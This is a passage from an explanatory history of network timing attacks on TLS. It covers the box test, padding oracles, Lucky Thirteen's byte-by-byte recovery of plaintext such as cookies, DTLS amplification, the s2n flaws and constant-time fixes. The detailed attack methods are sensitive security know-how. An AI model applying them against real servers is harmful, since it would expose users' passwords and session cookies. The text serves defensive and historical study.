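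- the average of all samples between two percentiles, an idea they took from Brumley and Boneh;
- the average of one percentile calculated separately for several subsets.

No other filter did better than the best single percentile, though averages between two percentiles came within a few percent. With the best filter for each host, the median residual noise was between 6.5 and 7.4 µs in the four Internet datasets and 0.05 µs on the local network. The mean was much higher, at 12 to 21 µs for the Internet datasets and 2.1 µs for the local network, because a few hosts were very noisy.

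An attacker can't tell in advance which percentile will be best. The best was the 12th for two idle computers joined by a cable, and the 0.9th when there was a switch between them.

### The box test

A filter gives the attacker one value for each request, and the attacker still has to decide whether two values differ by more than chance. The box test, which Crosby and colleagues devised for this, uses two percentiles *i* and *j*, with *i* below *j*. If *q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*X*) is the *i*-th percentile of a set of samples *X*, then the "box" of *X* is the interval from *q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*X*) to *q*<sub>*j*</sub>(*X*). The attacker concludes that request *X* takes less time than request *Y* if

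*q*<sub>*j*</sub>(*X*) < *q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*Y*)

so that the whole box of *X* lies before the box of *Y*. If the boxes overlap, the attacker concludes that there is no detectable difference.

Suppose request B really takes 3 µs longer than request A, and the attacker collects 20 samples of each. Here are some invented response times in microseconds, already sorted:

- **A:** 95, 101, 101, 102, 102, 103, 104, 106, 109, 113, 118, 124, 131, 139, 148, 160, 175, 196, 230, 310
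- **B:** 94, 104, 104, 105, 105, 106, 107, 108, 110, 112, 116, 121, 128, 135, 143, 152, 166, 184, 210, 265

With 20 samples, the 10th percentile is the second value and the 20th percentile is the fourth.

| Method | A | B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 95 | 94 | B is faster (wrong) |
| Median (10th value) | 113 | 112 | B is faster (wrong) |
| Mean | 138.4 | 133.8 | B is faster (wrong) |
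| Box from 10th to 20th percentile | 101–102 | 104–105 | A is faster (right) |
| Box from 10th to 40th percentile | 101–106 | 104–108 | No difference (wrong) |

The last row shows the effect of a box that is too wide. *Web Timing Attacks Made Practical* (Morgan and Morgan, 2015) explains that wide boxes overlap too often, so the test misses real differences, while narrow boxes produce false alarms. A box narrowed to a single percentile nearly always indicates a difference, because two measured values are rarely identical.

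The better-known alternatives to the box test did worse. Crosby and colleagues rejected the ordinary *t*-test, which compares means, because the means were unstable. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which sorts both sets of samples together and checks whether one set has the lower ranks, performed poorly. It uses all the samples, including the noisy upper half. A *t*-test applied to percentiles instead of raw samples achieved half the resolution of the box test.

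### Resolution by network and number of samples

Crosby and colleagues then simulated attacks with their recorded data. For each host, they drew *N* samples for each of two waiting times and applied the box test. They did this 200 times with different waiting times, to count missed differences, and 200 times with the same waiting time, to count false alarms. A host's resolution was the smallest difference for which both error rates stayed below 5%. Once the difference passed a certain size, the rate of missed differences fell quickly to zero.

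| Network | Samples per request | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 500 | Hundreds of nanoseconds for many hosts |
| Local | 1,000 | 200 ns |
| Local | 2,000 | 100 ns |
| Local | 10,000 | Below 50 ns (extrapolated) |
| Internet | 500 | Around 100 µs; 30 or 50 µs for the best hosts |
| Internet | 1,000 | 30 µs |
| Internet | 10,000 | Below 35 µs for 31 of 124 hosts |

The study gives 30 µs in one passage and 50 µs in another for the best Internet hosts with 500 samples. Its conclusion mentions 20 µs, but only with "hundreds or possibly thousands" of measurements. The local figure for 10,000 samples is an extrapolation because the server had too few waiting times below 100 ns to test it.

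The density formula gives a similar answer for the local network. If 39% of samples lie evenly within 2 µs, the density is 0.195 per microsecond. With 1,000 samples, the standard deviation of the 10th percentile is about 49 ns, assuming the percentile falls within that 2 µs window. To tell two such values apart with a 5% chance each of a false positive and a false negative, the attacker needs a difference of 3.29 × √2 × 49 ns, or about 230 ns, compared with the 200 ns that Crosby and colleagues measured.

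Filtering also helps substantially over the Internet. With the standard deviation of 780 µs reported between Israel and Michigan, an attacker who only averaged would need about 14,600 samples per request to detect a difference of 30 µs, about 15 times the 1,000 that the box test needed. The two figures come from different networks and years, however.

Crosby and colleagues varied the number of samples, *N*, from 10 to 10,000, and resolution improved with more samples for every host. By their 50 µs figure, the best host with 500 samples did worse than a quarter of all hosts with 10,000. At every sample count, the best quarter of the hosts could detect differences a third the size of those the worst quarter could detect. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected, so an attacker at a poor location needs about nine times as many samples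 as one at a good location to detect the same difference. An attacker who controls many machines can try them all and use the best one.

### Distance, hardware and load

Neither travel time nor the number of network hops to the server correlated significantly with a host's residual noise. The host with the least residual noise in dataset A, 2 µs, was on another continent. In dataset D, a host two hops from the server had twice the residual noise of the best host, which was 24 hops away. On the local network, the noisiest client was on the same campus but behind a traffic shaper, a device that deliberately delays packets to control bandwidth. Without this client, the mean residual noise for the local network falls from 2.1 to 0.22 µs.

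The computers at either end could matter more than the network between them. One measuring machine, a laptop with a Pentium 4 processor, recorded a response time of 180 µs for about 40% of its samples at every waiting time from 100 ns to 80 µs. Crosby and colleagues first suspected a router or switch, but in later tests between four other computers, the fault appeared only when a Pentium 4 did the measuring. They guessed that its power-saving features were responsible. An attacker can avoid such problems by testing the measuring machine beforehand.

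The network card made an even larger difference. Two computers connected through a switch had a residual noise of 49 ns with their basic built-in network adapters and 1,419 ns with faster Intel gigabit cards. The Intel cards used interrupt coalescing, collecting several packets before interrupting the processor. Switching this off reduced the noise to 676 ns, still 14 times that of the built-in adapters. Crosby and colleagues concluded that some high-performance servers may be safer because of their hardware. But the noise from the Intel cards changed with the waiting time, which breaks the assumption behind their calculation, so the ratios between the cards are only approximate.

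To see how server load affects timing, they timed requests for a small file from an Apache web server when it was idle, when it was handling a steady sequence of requests, and when it was handling 30 requests at once. Both loads kept the processor fully occupied and used more data than fit in memory. The measuring client sent most of each request and held back the last part until the server had processed the rest, so the measurement excluded the jitter of opening a connection.

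With 1,000 samples, even the heavier load added only about 1 µs of noise, which is negligible next to the roughly 20 µs from the Internet but not on a local network. By the study's rule of thumb, an attacker can detect a difference of about 3.4 times the residual noise, so 1 µs of noise would hide anything below 3.4 µs. The local figures of 100 and 200 ns therefore apply to a quiet server. The Apache test also covered only one kind of request, and queueing under heavy load, which later researchers modelled, can add more noise.

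### Could the OpenSSL attack have worked over the Internet?

Crosby and colleagues applied their results to the attack that had failed in 2003. They ran it on a 1.8 GHz Athlon and found a timing signal of about 30,000 processor cycles, or 16 µs. Any host on their local network should be able to detect this signal with a few hundred measurements. They estimated that, over the Internet, four hosts in dataset D could have carried out the attack with fewer than 10,000 measurements per key bit and the others would have needed many more.

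Finding 256 bits at 10,000 measurements per bit requires 2.56 million requests, less than twice the number Brumley and Boneh sent over their local network. At one request every 80 ms, this would take nearly two and a half days.

The estimate shows that such an attack was plausible for a few well-placed hosts, but nobody had carried it out. Crosby and colleagues acknowledged that their methods didn't directly apply, because the 16 µs is an average over many ciphertexts and the difference for any one of them varies. The time difference also varies from bit to bit, and Acıiçmez and colleagues measured an average of only 0.27 µs for bits 5 to 31 with Brumley and Boneh's method. If the Athlon behaved similarly, those bits would need more than a thousand times as many samples, even allowing for its slower clock. Although an attacker needs only one host, four out of 124 is a small share.

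### Where the estimates are too optimistic

Some of the study's choices favour the attacker. The server was otherwise idle, while the clients ran in the background on machines that other people were using. In a real attack, the server would be busy with other work and the attacker's machine would be dedicated to the attack. The server in the study also answered single UDP packets, whereas a web server has to handle connections and encryption.

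The largest advantage came from how Crosby and colleagues chose the box. For each host, they tried 12,000 pairs of percentiles and kept the pair that gave the fewest errors, which they could do only because they knew the right answers. For more than half of the hosts, both chosen percentiles were below the 6th. They intended the result as an upper limit on what an attacker could do, but it is probably a little too high even for that, because the best of 12,000 pairs did well partly by luck. A pair with a true error rate of 8% will show an error rate below 5% in about one in 25 tests of 200 trials.

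A real attacker has to find the percentiles by practising on a similar machine, preferably one near the target. Earlier researchers had found no choice of percentiles that was safe for every distribution of response times, so Morgan and Morgan wrote a training procedure for security testers. It starts with a box one percentile wide, tries every position up to the median, and keeps the five best. It then tries widths from half a percentile to six, picks the one that best balances missed differences against false alarms, and searches for the best position again.

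Without such training, the box test can be unreliable. Dunsche, Maehren and colleagues (2024), in *With Great Power Come Great Side Channels*, tested Mona, a tool that tries every box with whole-number percentiles and reports a leak if any pair of boxes does not overlap. When they compared sets of samples with no real difference, Mona raised a false alarm in 40.8% of trials with 15,000 samples per set and in none with 500,000. This is partly due to Mona's design, because trying so many boxes raises the chance of a false alarm. But Kario (2023), in *Out of the Box Testing*, also found many false alarms with small sets of samples, and objects that the test assumes samples are independent, when real response times are not.

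Processors and networks have also changed since 2004 and 2005. According to *Time and Time Again* (Vanderlinden, Van Goethem and Vanhoef, 2026), timing attacks have become harder because faster processors produce smaller timing signals and more congested networks add jitter.

### Where they are too pessimistic

The box test itself limits resolution. More samples bring the ends of a box closer to the true percentiles but don't make the box narrower. If the slower request shifts the whole distribution by Δ, the boxes separate only when Δ is larger than the box's width in time. Where the probability density is 0.195 per microsecond, a box one percentile wide covers about 51 ns, so it can't reveal a smaller difference. To detect one, the attacker has to narrow the box, which is safe only with more samples.

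Experiments with Mona, whose boxes are all at least one percentile wide, support this. With 500,000 samples and a shift of about 1% of the processing time, Mona detected the difference in only 33% of trials. Dunsche and colleagues' test, which compares every tenth percentile and sets its threshold from the data, detected it in 97.5%.

Schinzel's 2012 talk *Time is NOT on Your Side* reported a similar floor on a single idle machine. The box test detected a difference of 160 ns with 16 measurements, but 20 or 40 ns took more than 300,000. Schinzel also added random delays of up to 1 ms as a defence, and the box test still detected a difference of 5 µs with about 4,000 measurements. The formula for averages gives around 70,000. Evenly spread random delays have a sharp lower edge, which low percentiles can pick out. However, Schinzel's counts rose and fell irregularly with the size of the difference,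 so any single count is weak evidence.

Another weakness is that the box test treats the two sets of samples separately. During one of Morgan and Morgan's tests, an Internet provider's temporary speed boost made the early replies much faster than the later ones, which split the response times into several peaks. Morgan and Morgan had sent the two kinds of request in pairs, close together in time. The boost affected both requests in a pair, so subtracting one response time from the other largely cancelled it out.

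Kario used paired tests to detect far smaller differences than Crosby and colleagues had detected. The simplest, the sign test, only counts how often each of the two requests is slower. Kario's server ran a loop that counted down from a number the client sent, and each extra step took less than a nanosecond.

| Network | Difference | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Same machine | 1 step, below 1 ns | 410,000 |
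| Gigabit Ethernet, one switch | 1 step, below 1 ns | 1.6 million |
| City network, 6 hops, about 5 km | 10 steps, about 3 ns | 284 million |

If a 100 ns difference takes 2,000 samples to detect, then by the square rule a difference of a third of a nanosecond would take roughly 200 million. Kario needed less than a hundredth of that on the local network. Better statistics may not explain all of the improvement. On one processor, Kario found an unexplained jump in sensitivity when the server's loop had 15 steps or fewer, and the Ethernet test used a loop of 10. The result for the city network also assumes that an attacker can send hundreds of millions of requests.

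The 100 ns figure is still used as a threshold. In their 2024 study of TLS libraries, Dunsche and colleagues mark differences above 100 ns as likely to be exploitable on a local network and those above 20 µs as likely to be exploitable over the Internet. This is reasonable for ranking leaks by urgency, but 100 ns was the resolution of one particular test with 2,000 samples, and an attacker with more samples can detect smaller differences. Crosby and colleagues' own advice was looser. They recommended that servers limit observable timing differences to "at most a few microseconds", which would have hidden the differences from the Internet hosts in their study but not from the local ones.

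## 2013 to 2016: Lucky Thirteen and the time TLS takes to check padding

According to Crosby and colleagues, an attacker on a local network can detect a timing difference of well under a microsecond. In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson's *Lucky Thirteen* used a difference of that size to recover the contents of TLS messages, such as a password or a login cookie, without finding a key. The difference came from how servers reject damaged records, and it remained after a fix for an earlier timing attack.

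### How TLS padded and encrypted a record

Up to version 1.2, a sender who used TLS with a block cipher such as AES usually protected each record in three steps:

1. Compute a MAC over an 8-byte sequence number, a 5-byte header and the data. With HMAC-SHA-1, a common choice, the tag is 20 bytes long.
2. Append the tag to the data, then add padding until the length is a multiple of the cipher's block size, which is 16 bytes for AES. The padding consists of *p* + 1 bytes that all have the value *p*, so a record may end in 0, in 1 1, in 2 2 2 and so on, up to 256 bytes with the value 255.
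3. Encrypt the result in cipher block chaining (CBC) mode, which mixes each block with the previous encrypted block.

If *P*<sub>*j*</sub> is a plaintext block, *C*<sub>*j*</sub> the matching ciphertext block and *D* the cipher's decryption function, the receiver computes

*P*<sub>*j*</sub> = *D*(*C*<sub>*j*</sub>) ⊕ *C*<sub>*j*−1</sub>

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two values bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. An attacker who flips a bit in *C*<sub>*j*−1</sub> therefore flips the same bit in *P*<sub>*j*</sub>, without knowing the key. The MAC should expose such changes, but it doesn't cover the padding, which the receiver has to interpret before it can find the tag.

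### Vaudenay's padding oracle and its timing form

In 2002, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed that an attacker can decrypt messages if the server reveals whether their padding is valid. The attacker puts a block they choose in front of the block they want to read and sends both to the server. They try the 256 possible values of the chosen block's last byte until the server accepts the padding. The decrypted record then almost certainly ends in 0, and one XOR gives the original byte. Next, the attacker changes the chosen block's last byte so that the record ends in 1, and tries values for the byte before it until the server accepts the padding again, which happens when the record ends in two 1s. Each byte takes 128 tries on average, so a 16-byte block takes about 2,000.

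TLS seemed safe from padding oracle attacks. It encrypted its error messages, so an attacker couldn't tell a padding error from a MAC error. It also ended the session after any error, and the next session used new keys.

Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues, in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*, got around both obstacles in 2003. OpenSSL checked the MAC only if the padding was valid, so it rejected invalid padding sooner. To enlarge the difference, the researchers put random blocks in front of the two needed to test a guess, up to the longest record TLS allows, about 18,000 bytes. With two switches and a firewall between attacker and server, response times then averaged 21.57 ms for invalid padding and 23.63 ms for valid padding, with standard deviations of 1.86 and 1.48 ms. The difference was larger than the jitter, so an attacker needed only a handful of samples per guess.

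Canvel and colleagues coped with the broken sessions by looking for a program that sends the same secret at the same place in every session. Microsoft's email program Outlook Express logged in to the mail server once for each folder every five minutes, and carried on after errors. With five folders, it supplied 60 sessions an hour. They calculated that 166 sessions would give a 50% chance of finding an eight-character password from a dictionary of 712,786 words, and 380 sessions a 99% chance. Eight random bytes would take 4,239 sessions for a 50% chance. If the user had set the program to check for mail every minute, 166 sessions would take about half an hour.

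### The repair and the leak it left

OpenSSL's developers published a fix in February 2003. The new code sends the same alert for padding errors and MAC errors, and according to a comment in the patch, the program should not reveal which kind occurred (OpenSSL, 2003). The code also checks the MAC even when the padding is invalid. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 of the TLS standard later required the same precautions.

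If the padding is malformed, the receiver can't tell where the data end and the tag begins, so it isn't clear which bytes the MAC check should cover. The standards recommended treating the record as if it had no padding. The check's duration would still depend slightly on the length of the data, but according to the standards this difference was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

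Others who noticed the leak also left it alone. Pironti, Strub and Bhargavan described effectively the same timing difference in 2012 and considered it too small to measure over a network. In ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013), the cryptographic engineer Adam Langley quotes a comment from the TLS code for the Go programming language. The comment describes the leak and how to use it to decrypt a record, then explains that the leak was accepted because OpenSSL leaked just as much.

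### Why 55 bytes take less time than 56

HMAC, the type of MAC that TLS uses, hashes the message together with the key and then hashes the result with the key again. SHA-1 processes its input in 64-byte blocks and runs its compression function, which accounts for nearly all the computation, once per block. Before hashing, it appends at least one marker byte and an 8-byte length field. A 55-byte message therefore exactly fills one block, since 55 + 1 + 8 = 64, while a 56-byte message needs two.

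The key takes up a block of its own at the start of each hash, and the second hash has one further block. For a message of up to 55 bytes, this makes four compressions in total: one for the key, one for the message and two for the second hash. For a message of ℓ bytes, the number is

⌈(ℓ − 55) / 64⌉ + 4

where the brackets mean rounding up. Messages of 56 to 119 bytes take five compressions. One compression takes about 500 to 1,000 processor cycles, or roughly 0.3 to 0.5 µs on the 1.87 GHz server that AlFardan and Paterson attacked.

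The Lucky Thirteen attack uses records whose length falls exactly on this boundary. Suppose the attacker sends four encrypted blocks, which decrypt to 64 bytes. The server removes what it interprets as padding, then the 20-byte tag, and computes the MAC over the remaining bytes plus the 13 bytes of sequence number and header.

| Decrypted record ends in | Padding removed | Data left | Length of MAC input | Compressions |
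|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single 0 | 1 byte | 43 bytes | 56 bytes | 5 |
| Valid padding of two or more bytes | At least 2 bytes | At most 42 bytes | At most 55 bytes | 4 |
| Anything else | None | 44 bytes | 57 bytes | 5 |

The MAC check fails in every case, and the server sends the same encrypted alert. But if the record ends in at least two bytes of valid padding, the server computes one fewer hash compression and sends the alert sooner.

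The 13 bytes in the attack's name are lucky for the attacker because they make the server reject a message faster when it ends in valid padding of at least two bytes. Twelve bytes would have helped the attacker more. The lengths would then have been 55 bytes for a single 0, at most 54 for longer valid padding, and 56 for invalid padding. A single 0 would also have produced a fast rejection, so the attacker could have searched for one byte at a time instead of having to get two right at once.

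### Recovering a block byte by byte

Let *C*\* be the ciphertext block the attacker wants to read, *P*\* its plaintext, and *C*′ the ciphertext block that came before *C*\*. The attacker chooses a 16-byte mask *M* and sends a record that ends in *C*′ ⊕ *M* followed by *C*\*. The server decrypts the last block to *P*\* ⊕ *M*.

The attacker first varies the last two bytes of the mask, which have 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible values. One of these values makes the record end in 1 1, which is valid padding, and the server rejects that record faster. Suppose *P*\* ends in the letters "ok", which have the codes 111 and 107. The fast rejection comes when the mask ends in 110 and 106, because 111 ⊕ 110 and 107 ⊕ 106 are both 1. The attacker then recovers the two letters by computing 110 ⊕ 1 = 111 and 106 ⊕ 1 = 107. Longer padding would also cause a fast rejection, but it is about 256 times less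 likely by chance. The attacker can rule it out by changing the third byte from the end and checking that the rejection is still fast.

The other 14 bytes are much easier to recover. The attacker changes the last two bytes of the mask to 109 and 105, which turns both known bytes into 2, and tries up to 256 values for the preceding mask byte until the decrypted record ends in 2 2 2. Continuing this way to the start of the block takes at most 14 × 256 = 3,584 more masks.

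These counts assume HMAC-SHA-1. With HMAC-MD5 or HMAC-SHA-256, whose tags are 16 and 32 bytes long, only valid padding of six bytes or more brings the MAC input down to 55 bytes. Guessing six bytes at once could take 2<sup>48</sup> masks, which is impractical. An attacker who knows five of the last six bytes can still recover the other eleven, using 256 masks for each.

The attacker must be on the path between client and server to copy the encrypted block and send the altered record in its place. As in 2003, each attempt ends the session, so the client has to send the same secret in the same position many times. The masks don't depend on the key, so the attack continues unchanged from one session to the next.

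### The OpenSSL measurements

AlFardan and Paterson tested OpenSSL 1.0.1 with the client, the attacker and the server on one 100-megabit switch. They began with an easier task, telling which of two known messages a record contained. Both messages were 288 bytes long. The first ended in 256 bytes with the value 255, and the second ended in a single 0 byte. The attacker cut off the encrypted tag and padding, so the server treated the end of the message as padding. It removed 256 bytes from the first message and one byte from the second. The MAC check for the longer remainder took at least four more compressions, and the median response times differed by about 2.5 µs.

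To decide between the messages, the attacker removed outliers, took the median of the samples and compared it with a threshold measured beforehand.

| Samples | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.756 |
| 4 | 0.858 |
| 16 | 0.951 |
| 64 | 0.992 |
| 128 | 1 |

Plaintext recovery depends on a single compression, so its signal is about a quarter as large, or 0.6 µs. In the next experiment, the attacker knew the second-to-last byte of a block and looked for the last one. The attacker timed all 256 masks equally often, took the same percentile of the response times for each, and chose the mask with the lowest value. This found the right byte 93% of the time with 128 samples per mask (2<sup>15</sup> sessions in total) and every time with 256 samples per mask (2<sup>16</sup> sessions). Many percentiles worked well, including the median, which had been a poor choice in Crosby and colleagues'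 measurements over the Internet.

The sample counts fit the earlier work. Crosby and colleagues needed 1,000 samples to detect a difference of 200 ns on a local network, so by the square rule a difference of 0.6 µs should take about 110. The attacker here needs somewhat more because they must distinguish the right mask from 255 wrong ones.

Without a known byte, the attacker has to test 65,536 masks. At 128 samples each, this takes 2<sup>23</sup> (8.4 million) sessions. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that these would take about 64 hours in their laboratory, or 36 sessions a second, with most of the time spent setting up and closing connections. They did not carry out this attack on TLS. Their evidence that it would work is that they recovered two unknown bytes in a related protocol, DTLS, with the same number of attempts and without amplifying the signal.

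### Fewer sessions for a browser cookie

An attacker who knows something about the plaintext can skip most of the masks. Passwords and cookies often use base64, which has only 64 characters. The last two bytes then have 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible values, and the attack needs 2<sup>19</sup> sessions (about 524,000) instead of 2<sup>23</sup>.

The lowest estimate for TLS is 2<sup>13</sup>, or 8,192, sessions per byte of a cookie, from 64 masks with 128 samples each. It borrows a technique from BEAST, a 2011 attack on TLS in browsers, and depends on several conditions:

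- The victim's browser runs the attacker's JavaScript, which opens the sessions. The browser adds the cookie to each request automatically.
- The script can change the length of the request, so that the block under attack contains only one unknown byte.
- The cookie uses base64.
- The attacker is also on the path, and close enough to the server to detect a difference of 0.6 µs.

At the laboratory's pace of 36 sessions a second, recovering a 16-byte cookie would take about an hour. AlFardan and Paterson calculated this figure from the one-byte experiment and didn't attack a real browser. In that experiment, 128 samples per mask gave the right answer 93% of the time. At that rate, the chance of getting all 16 bytes right would be 31%. Having 64 candidates instead of 256 should improve these odds, and an attacker could repeat doubtful bytes.

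Other libraries leaked different amounts. GnuTLS always removed as many bytes as the last byte indicated, even if they weren't valid padding, so the time the MAC check took depended only on that byte. AlFardan and Paterson recovered up to four bits of it, with far fewer sessions than the OpenSSL attack needed. PolarSSL handled padding much as OpenSSL did but by default sent no alert after a decryption error, so the attacker had nothing to time.

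### DTLS: no broken sessions and a larger signal

DTLS is a version of TLS for voice, video and other traffic that tolerates lost packets. Because packets can arrive damaged, a receiver may discard a bad record and continue the session with the same keys. An attacker can therefore make millions of attempts in one session and doesn't need a client that keeps sending the same secret.

However, the receiver discards the record silently, so the attacker has no error message to time. A year before Lucky Thirteen, AlFardan and Paterson solved this problem in *Plaintext-Recovery Attacks Against Datagram TLS* by using Heartbeat, an extension that lets one side check whether the other is still there. The attacker sends the altered record, immediately followed by a Heartbeat request copied from the victim's traffic. The server processes packets in order, so any extra time it spends on the record delays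 the Heartbeat reply.

The attacker can enlarge the timing difference by sending *n* copies of the altered record before the Heartbeat request, so that the server repeats the same work *n* times and the differences add up. The copies must arrive fast enough to keep the server busy, but not so fast that they overflow its buffer. In one test with trains of 160 packets, the response times for valid and invalid padding formed two peaks more than 500 µs apart, and each distribution stayed within 50 µs of its peak. Longer packets didn't always help, because with AES the server sometimes finished one packet before the attacker had sent the next, and the difference stopped accumulating.

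The 2012 attack used the 2003 flaw, which OpenSSL's developers had never repaired in DTLS. For each possible value of a byte, the attacker sent ten trains of two packets and kept the fastest reply time. Valid padding led to a longer check, so the attacker picked the value with the
longest of these times. This found the right byte 99.6% of the time, which implies a 94% chance of getting a whole block right. The researchers had turned off DTLS's protection against repeated packets, which OpenSSL enables by default. With the protection on, the attacker can use each Heartbeat request only once and has to wait for the victim to send more.

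In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson used the same packet trains to amplify Lucky Thirteen's timing difference of one hash compression. Each trial consisted of one train followed by one Heartbeat request.

| Unknown bytes | Packets per train | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with its neighbour known | 10 | 2<sup>8</sup> (256) | 0.266 |
| 1, with its neighbour known | 10 | 2<sup>11</sup> (2,048) | Reliable |
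| 2 | 10 | 2<sup>19</sup> (524,000) | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2<sup>22</sup> (4.2 million) | Above 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2<sup>23</sup> (8.4 million) | Reliable |

Sending ten packets per train reduced the number of trials by a factor of about 16. Under the square rule, the reduction would have been a factor of 100 if the signal had grown tenfold and the noise had stayed the same, so the longer trains probably added noise. The number of altered packets fell much less than the number of trials, from 8.4 million to 5.2 million. The larger advantage of DTLS is that the attacker can send all these packets in a single session.

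### Nobody tested the attack from farther away

All of these experiments ran on one local network. AlFardan and Paterson expected that, from more than a couple of network hops away, the attack on TLS would fail or need a very large number of sessions. The most plausible attackers were therefore a hostile network provider or another customer in the same data centre. They expected remote attacks on DTLS to work, because longer trains of packets could raise the signal above the jitter, but they didn't try one.

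Crosby and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how long the attack on TLS would take over the Internet. Their test needed 1,000 samples to detect a difference of 30 µs. By the square rule, detecting 0.6 µs would take 2.5 million samples per mask. Testing all 65,536 masks would then take about 160 billion sessions, or more than 140 years at 36 sessions a second. Even the cookie attack would take 160 million sessions, or about 50 days, for each byte. AlFardan and Paterson wrote on their website about Lucky Thirteen that the attack posed no significant danger to ordinary users in its current form, but that attacks improve with time.

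### Random delays and constant-time checks

The same website advises against random delays as a defence because an attacker can average them out, as Kocher noted in 1996. Amazon's developers later tried to make the delays so large that averaging would be infeasible.

To remove the timing difference, AlFardan and Paterson first wrote a modest repair that always loops over the maximum amount of padding and adds dummy compressions so that every record of a given length gets the same number. In their test with two known messages, this reduced the gap between the medians from 2.5 µs to 0.32 µs. An attacker with 128 samples then identified the correct message 68% of the time, compared with 75.6% from a single sample before the repair. The remaining signal for plaintext recovery would be about 80 ns, which is small but could still be measured on a local network.

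OpenSSL's patch went further and took about 500 lines of new code. In the ImperialViolet post, Langley sets a strict goal: the processor should execute the same instructions and access the same memory locations whatever the decrypted record contains. The total length of the record is public, but the lengths of its parts are secret. This makes three ordinary steps difficult:

- **Checking the padding.** The program reads as many bytes as the longest possible padding would occupy. It computes a bit mask for each one, all ones if the byte belongs to the padding and all zeros if it doesn't, and uses the mask to discard irrelevant results without branching.
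- **Computing the MAC.** The secret length can change the number of hash blocks by up to six. The program processes all the blocks that might be needed, extracts a hash value after each and uses another mask to keep the right one.
- **Finding the tag.** The program reads every position where the tag could be and copies it into a small buffer. The tag may end up rotated there, and the program has to rotate it back without revealing by how much.

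Despite this care, AlFardan and Paterson found a timing difference in an early version of the patch. Langley measured a median of 18,020 cycles for a record with a lot of padding and 18,004 for one with little. The difference came from a single division. On Intel processors, the time a division takes depends on the numbers involved, so code can execute identical instructions and still leak information through its timing. Langley added a large constant to the number being divided so that the division always took the full time. The difference was probably too small to exploit, but a DTLS attacker could amplify it, and a future attacker might run code on the same machine.

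### Amazon's s2n

In June 2015 Amazon released s2n, a TLS library of about 6,000 lines, compared with about 70,000 for the equivalent part of OpenSSL. It had gone through three outside security evaluations. It had two defences against Lucky Thirteen, one to equalise the MAC computation and one to delay every error message by a random time of up to ten seconds. In *Lucky Microseconds*, Albrecht and Paterson found a flaw in each defence.

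To equalise the work, s2n fed the same number of bytes to its hash function for every record of a given length. But a hash function collects bytes in a buffer and runs a compression only when the buffer holds 64 bytes or the program requests the final result. For an 80-byte decrypted record with a 32-byte tag, a last byte between 0 and 4 leaves at least 43 bytes of data. With the 13 header bytes, that makes 56 or more, which takes five compressions. If the last byte is 5 or higher, the total is at most 55, which takes four. The extra bytes s2n then supplied brought the buffer to 60 bytes in both cases, so they never triggered a compression.

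This made the attack easier than the original. The duration depended only on the last byte, so the attacker needed at most 72 masks to find it, not counting repetitions to overcome noise. The defence also failed with HMAC-SHA-256, for which a Lucky Thirteen attacker would have had to guess six bytes at once. In *Lucky 13 in Amazon S2N*, Birr-Pixton (2015) published an email that had warned Amazon of the counting problem on 1 July, four days before Albrecht and Paterson reported it.

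The random delay did not hide the difference, because s2n produced it with the system function usleep, which accepts only whole microseconds. One compression took about 500 cycles, or 0.15 µs at 3.3 GHz. Suppose the server's work takes either 40.30 or 40.45 µs, and it then sleeps for exactly 7,000,000 µs. The total still ends in .30 or .45, so the attacker can ignore the whole microseconds and look only at the fraction. An attacker who instead averaged full response times would need about 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> samples per class if the delays were spread evenly over ten seconds.

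In practice, usleep wakes up a little late, by varying amounts, which blurs the fraction. Albrecht and Paterson found that enough of the pattern survived to tell the two cases apart. They simulated the relevant code with delays of up to 0.1 seconds and estimated that an attacker would need about 280 samples. Only one in a hundred of s2n's delays is that short, and the attacker has to discard the rest, so their estimate for s2n's full range was 28,000 sessions.

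The researchers called this estimate optimistic, and their test of the real library supports that. Even after they shortened the maximum delay to 10 ms, the two distributions were far more alike than in the simulation. An attacker would need between 31,000 and 63,000 samples, by the same rule for converting similarity into a number of samples. In the unmodified library, only about one delay in a thousand is under 10 ms, so the attack would require tens of millions of sessions.

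Albrecht and Paterson took these measurements on the server's own machine and did not recover a complete plaintext. Across a network, jitter of more than a microsecond would make the timing difference even harder to measure. A realistic attacker would probably have to run code on the same physical computer, which Albrecht and Paterson considered possible in a cloud. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, stressed that any practical attack would be very difficult.

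Amazon changed s2n to count compressions instead of bytes. It also replaced usleep with nanosleep, which works in nanoseconds and produced delays close enough to uniform to stop the attack. The new delays mattered because other researchers soon found that the first version of the compression fix still leaked timing information.

### A flaw in OpenSSL's repair and the end of the construction

OpenSSL's more careful repair also contained a mistake, which Juraj Somorovsky found with an automated TLS testing tool and the developers corrected in May 2016 as CVE-2016-2107. The constant-time code for processors with built-in AES instructions always read the same bytes, but it no longer checked that the record was long enough to hold both a tag and the padding. For certain records that consisted entirely of padding, the server returned a different error than usual. This reopened a padding oracle,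 which Somorovsky detected from the error message rather than from timing.

For the long term, AlFardan and Paterson advised replacing CBC in TLS with authenticated encryption, which combines encryption and the integrity check in one algorithm. TLS 1.2 already offered this, but in January 2013 only 11.4% of 200,000 surveyed websites supported that version. Many sites relied on the stream cipher RC4, which needs no padding, until researchers found serious weaknesses in it too. According to Albrecht and Paterson, the attacks on CBC and RC4 together did much to push websites towards TLS 1.2.

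TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed the CBC construction and allows only authenticated encryption. A sender can still add padding to hide the length of a message, but the integrity check covers this padding, and the receiver examines the padding only after the check succeeds.

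## 2011 to 2020: Signing and key-exchange secrets leaked by leading zero bits

Lucky Thirteen worked because a server needs more time to hash 56 bytes than 55. Between 2011 and 2020, researchers found four attacks that rely instead on the length of a secret number. A random 256-bit number starts with a zero bit half the time, and with eight zero bits one time in 256. Many programs skip leading zeros, as people do when they write 47 instead of 0047, so they finish sooner when the secret is short. A fast reply therefore suggests the top bits of the secret are zero.

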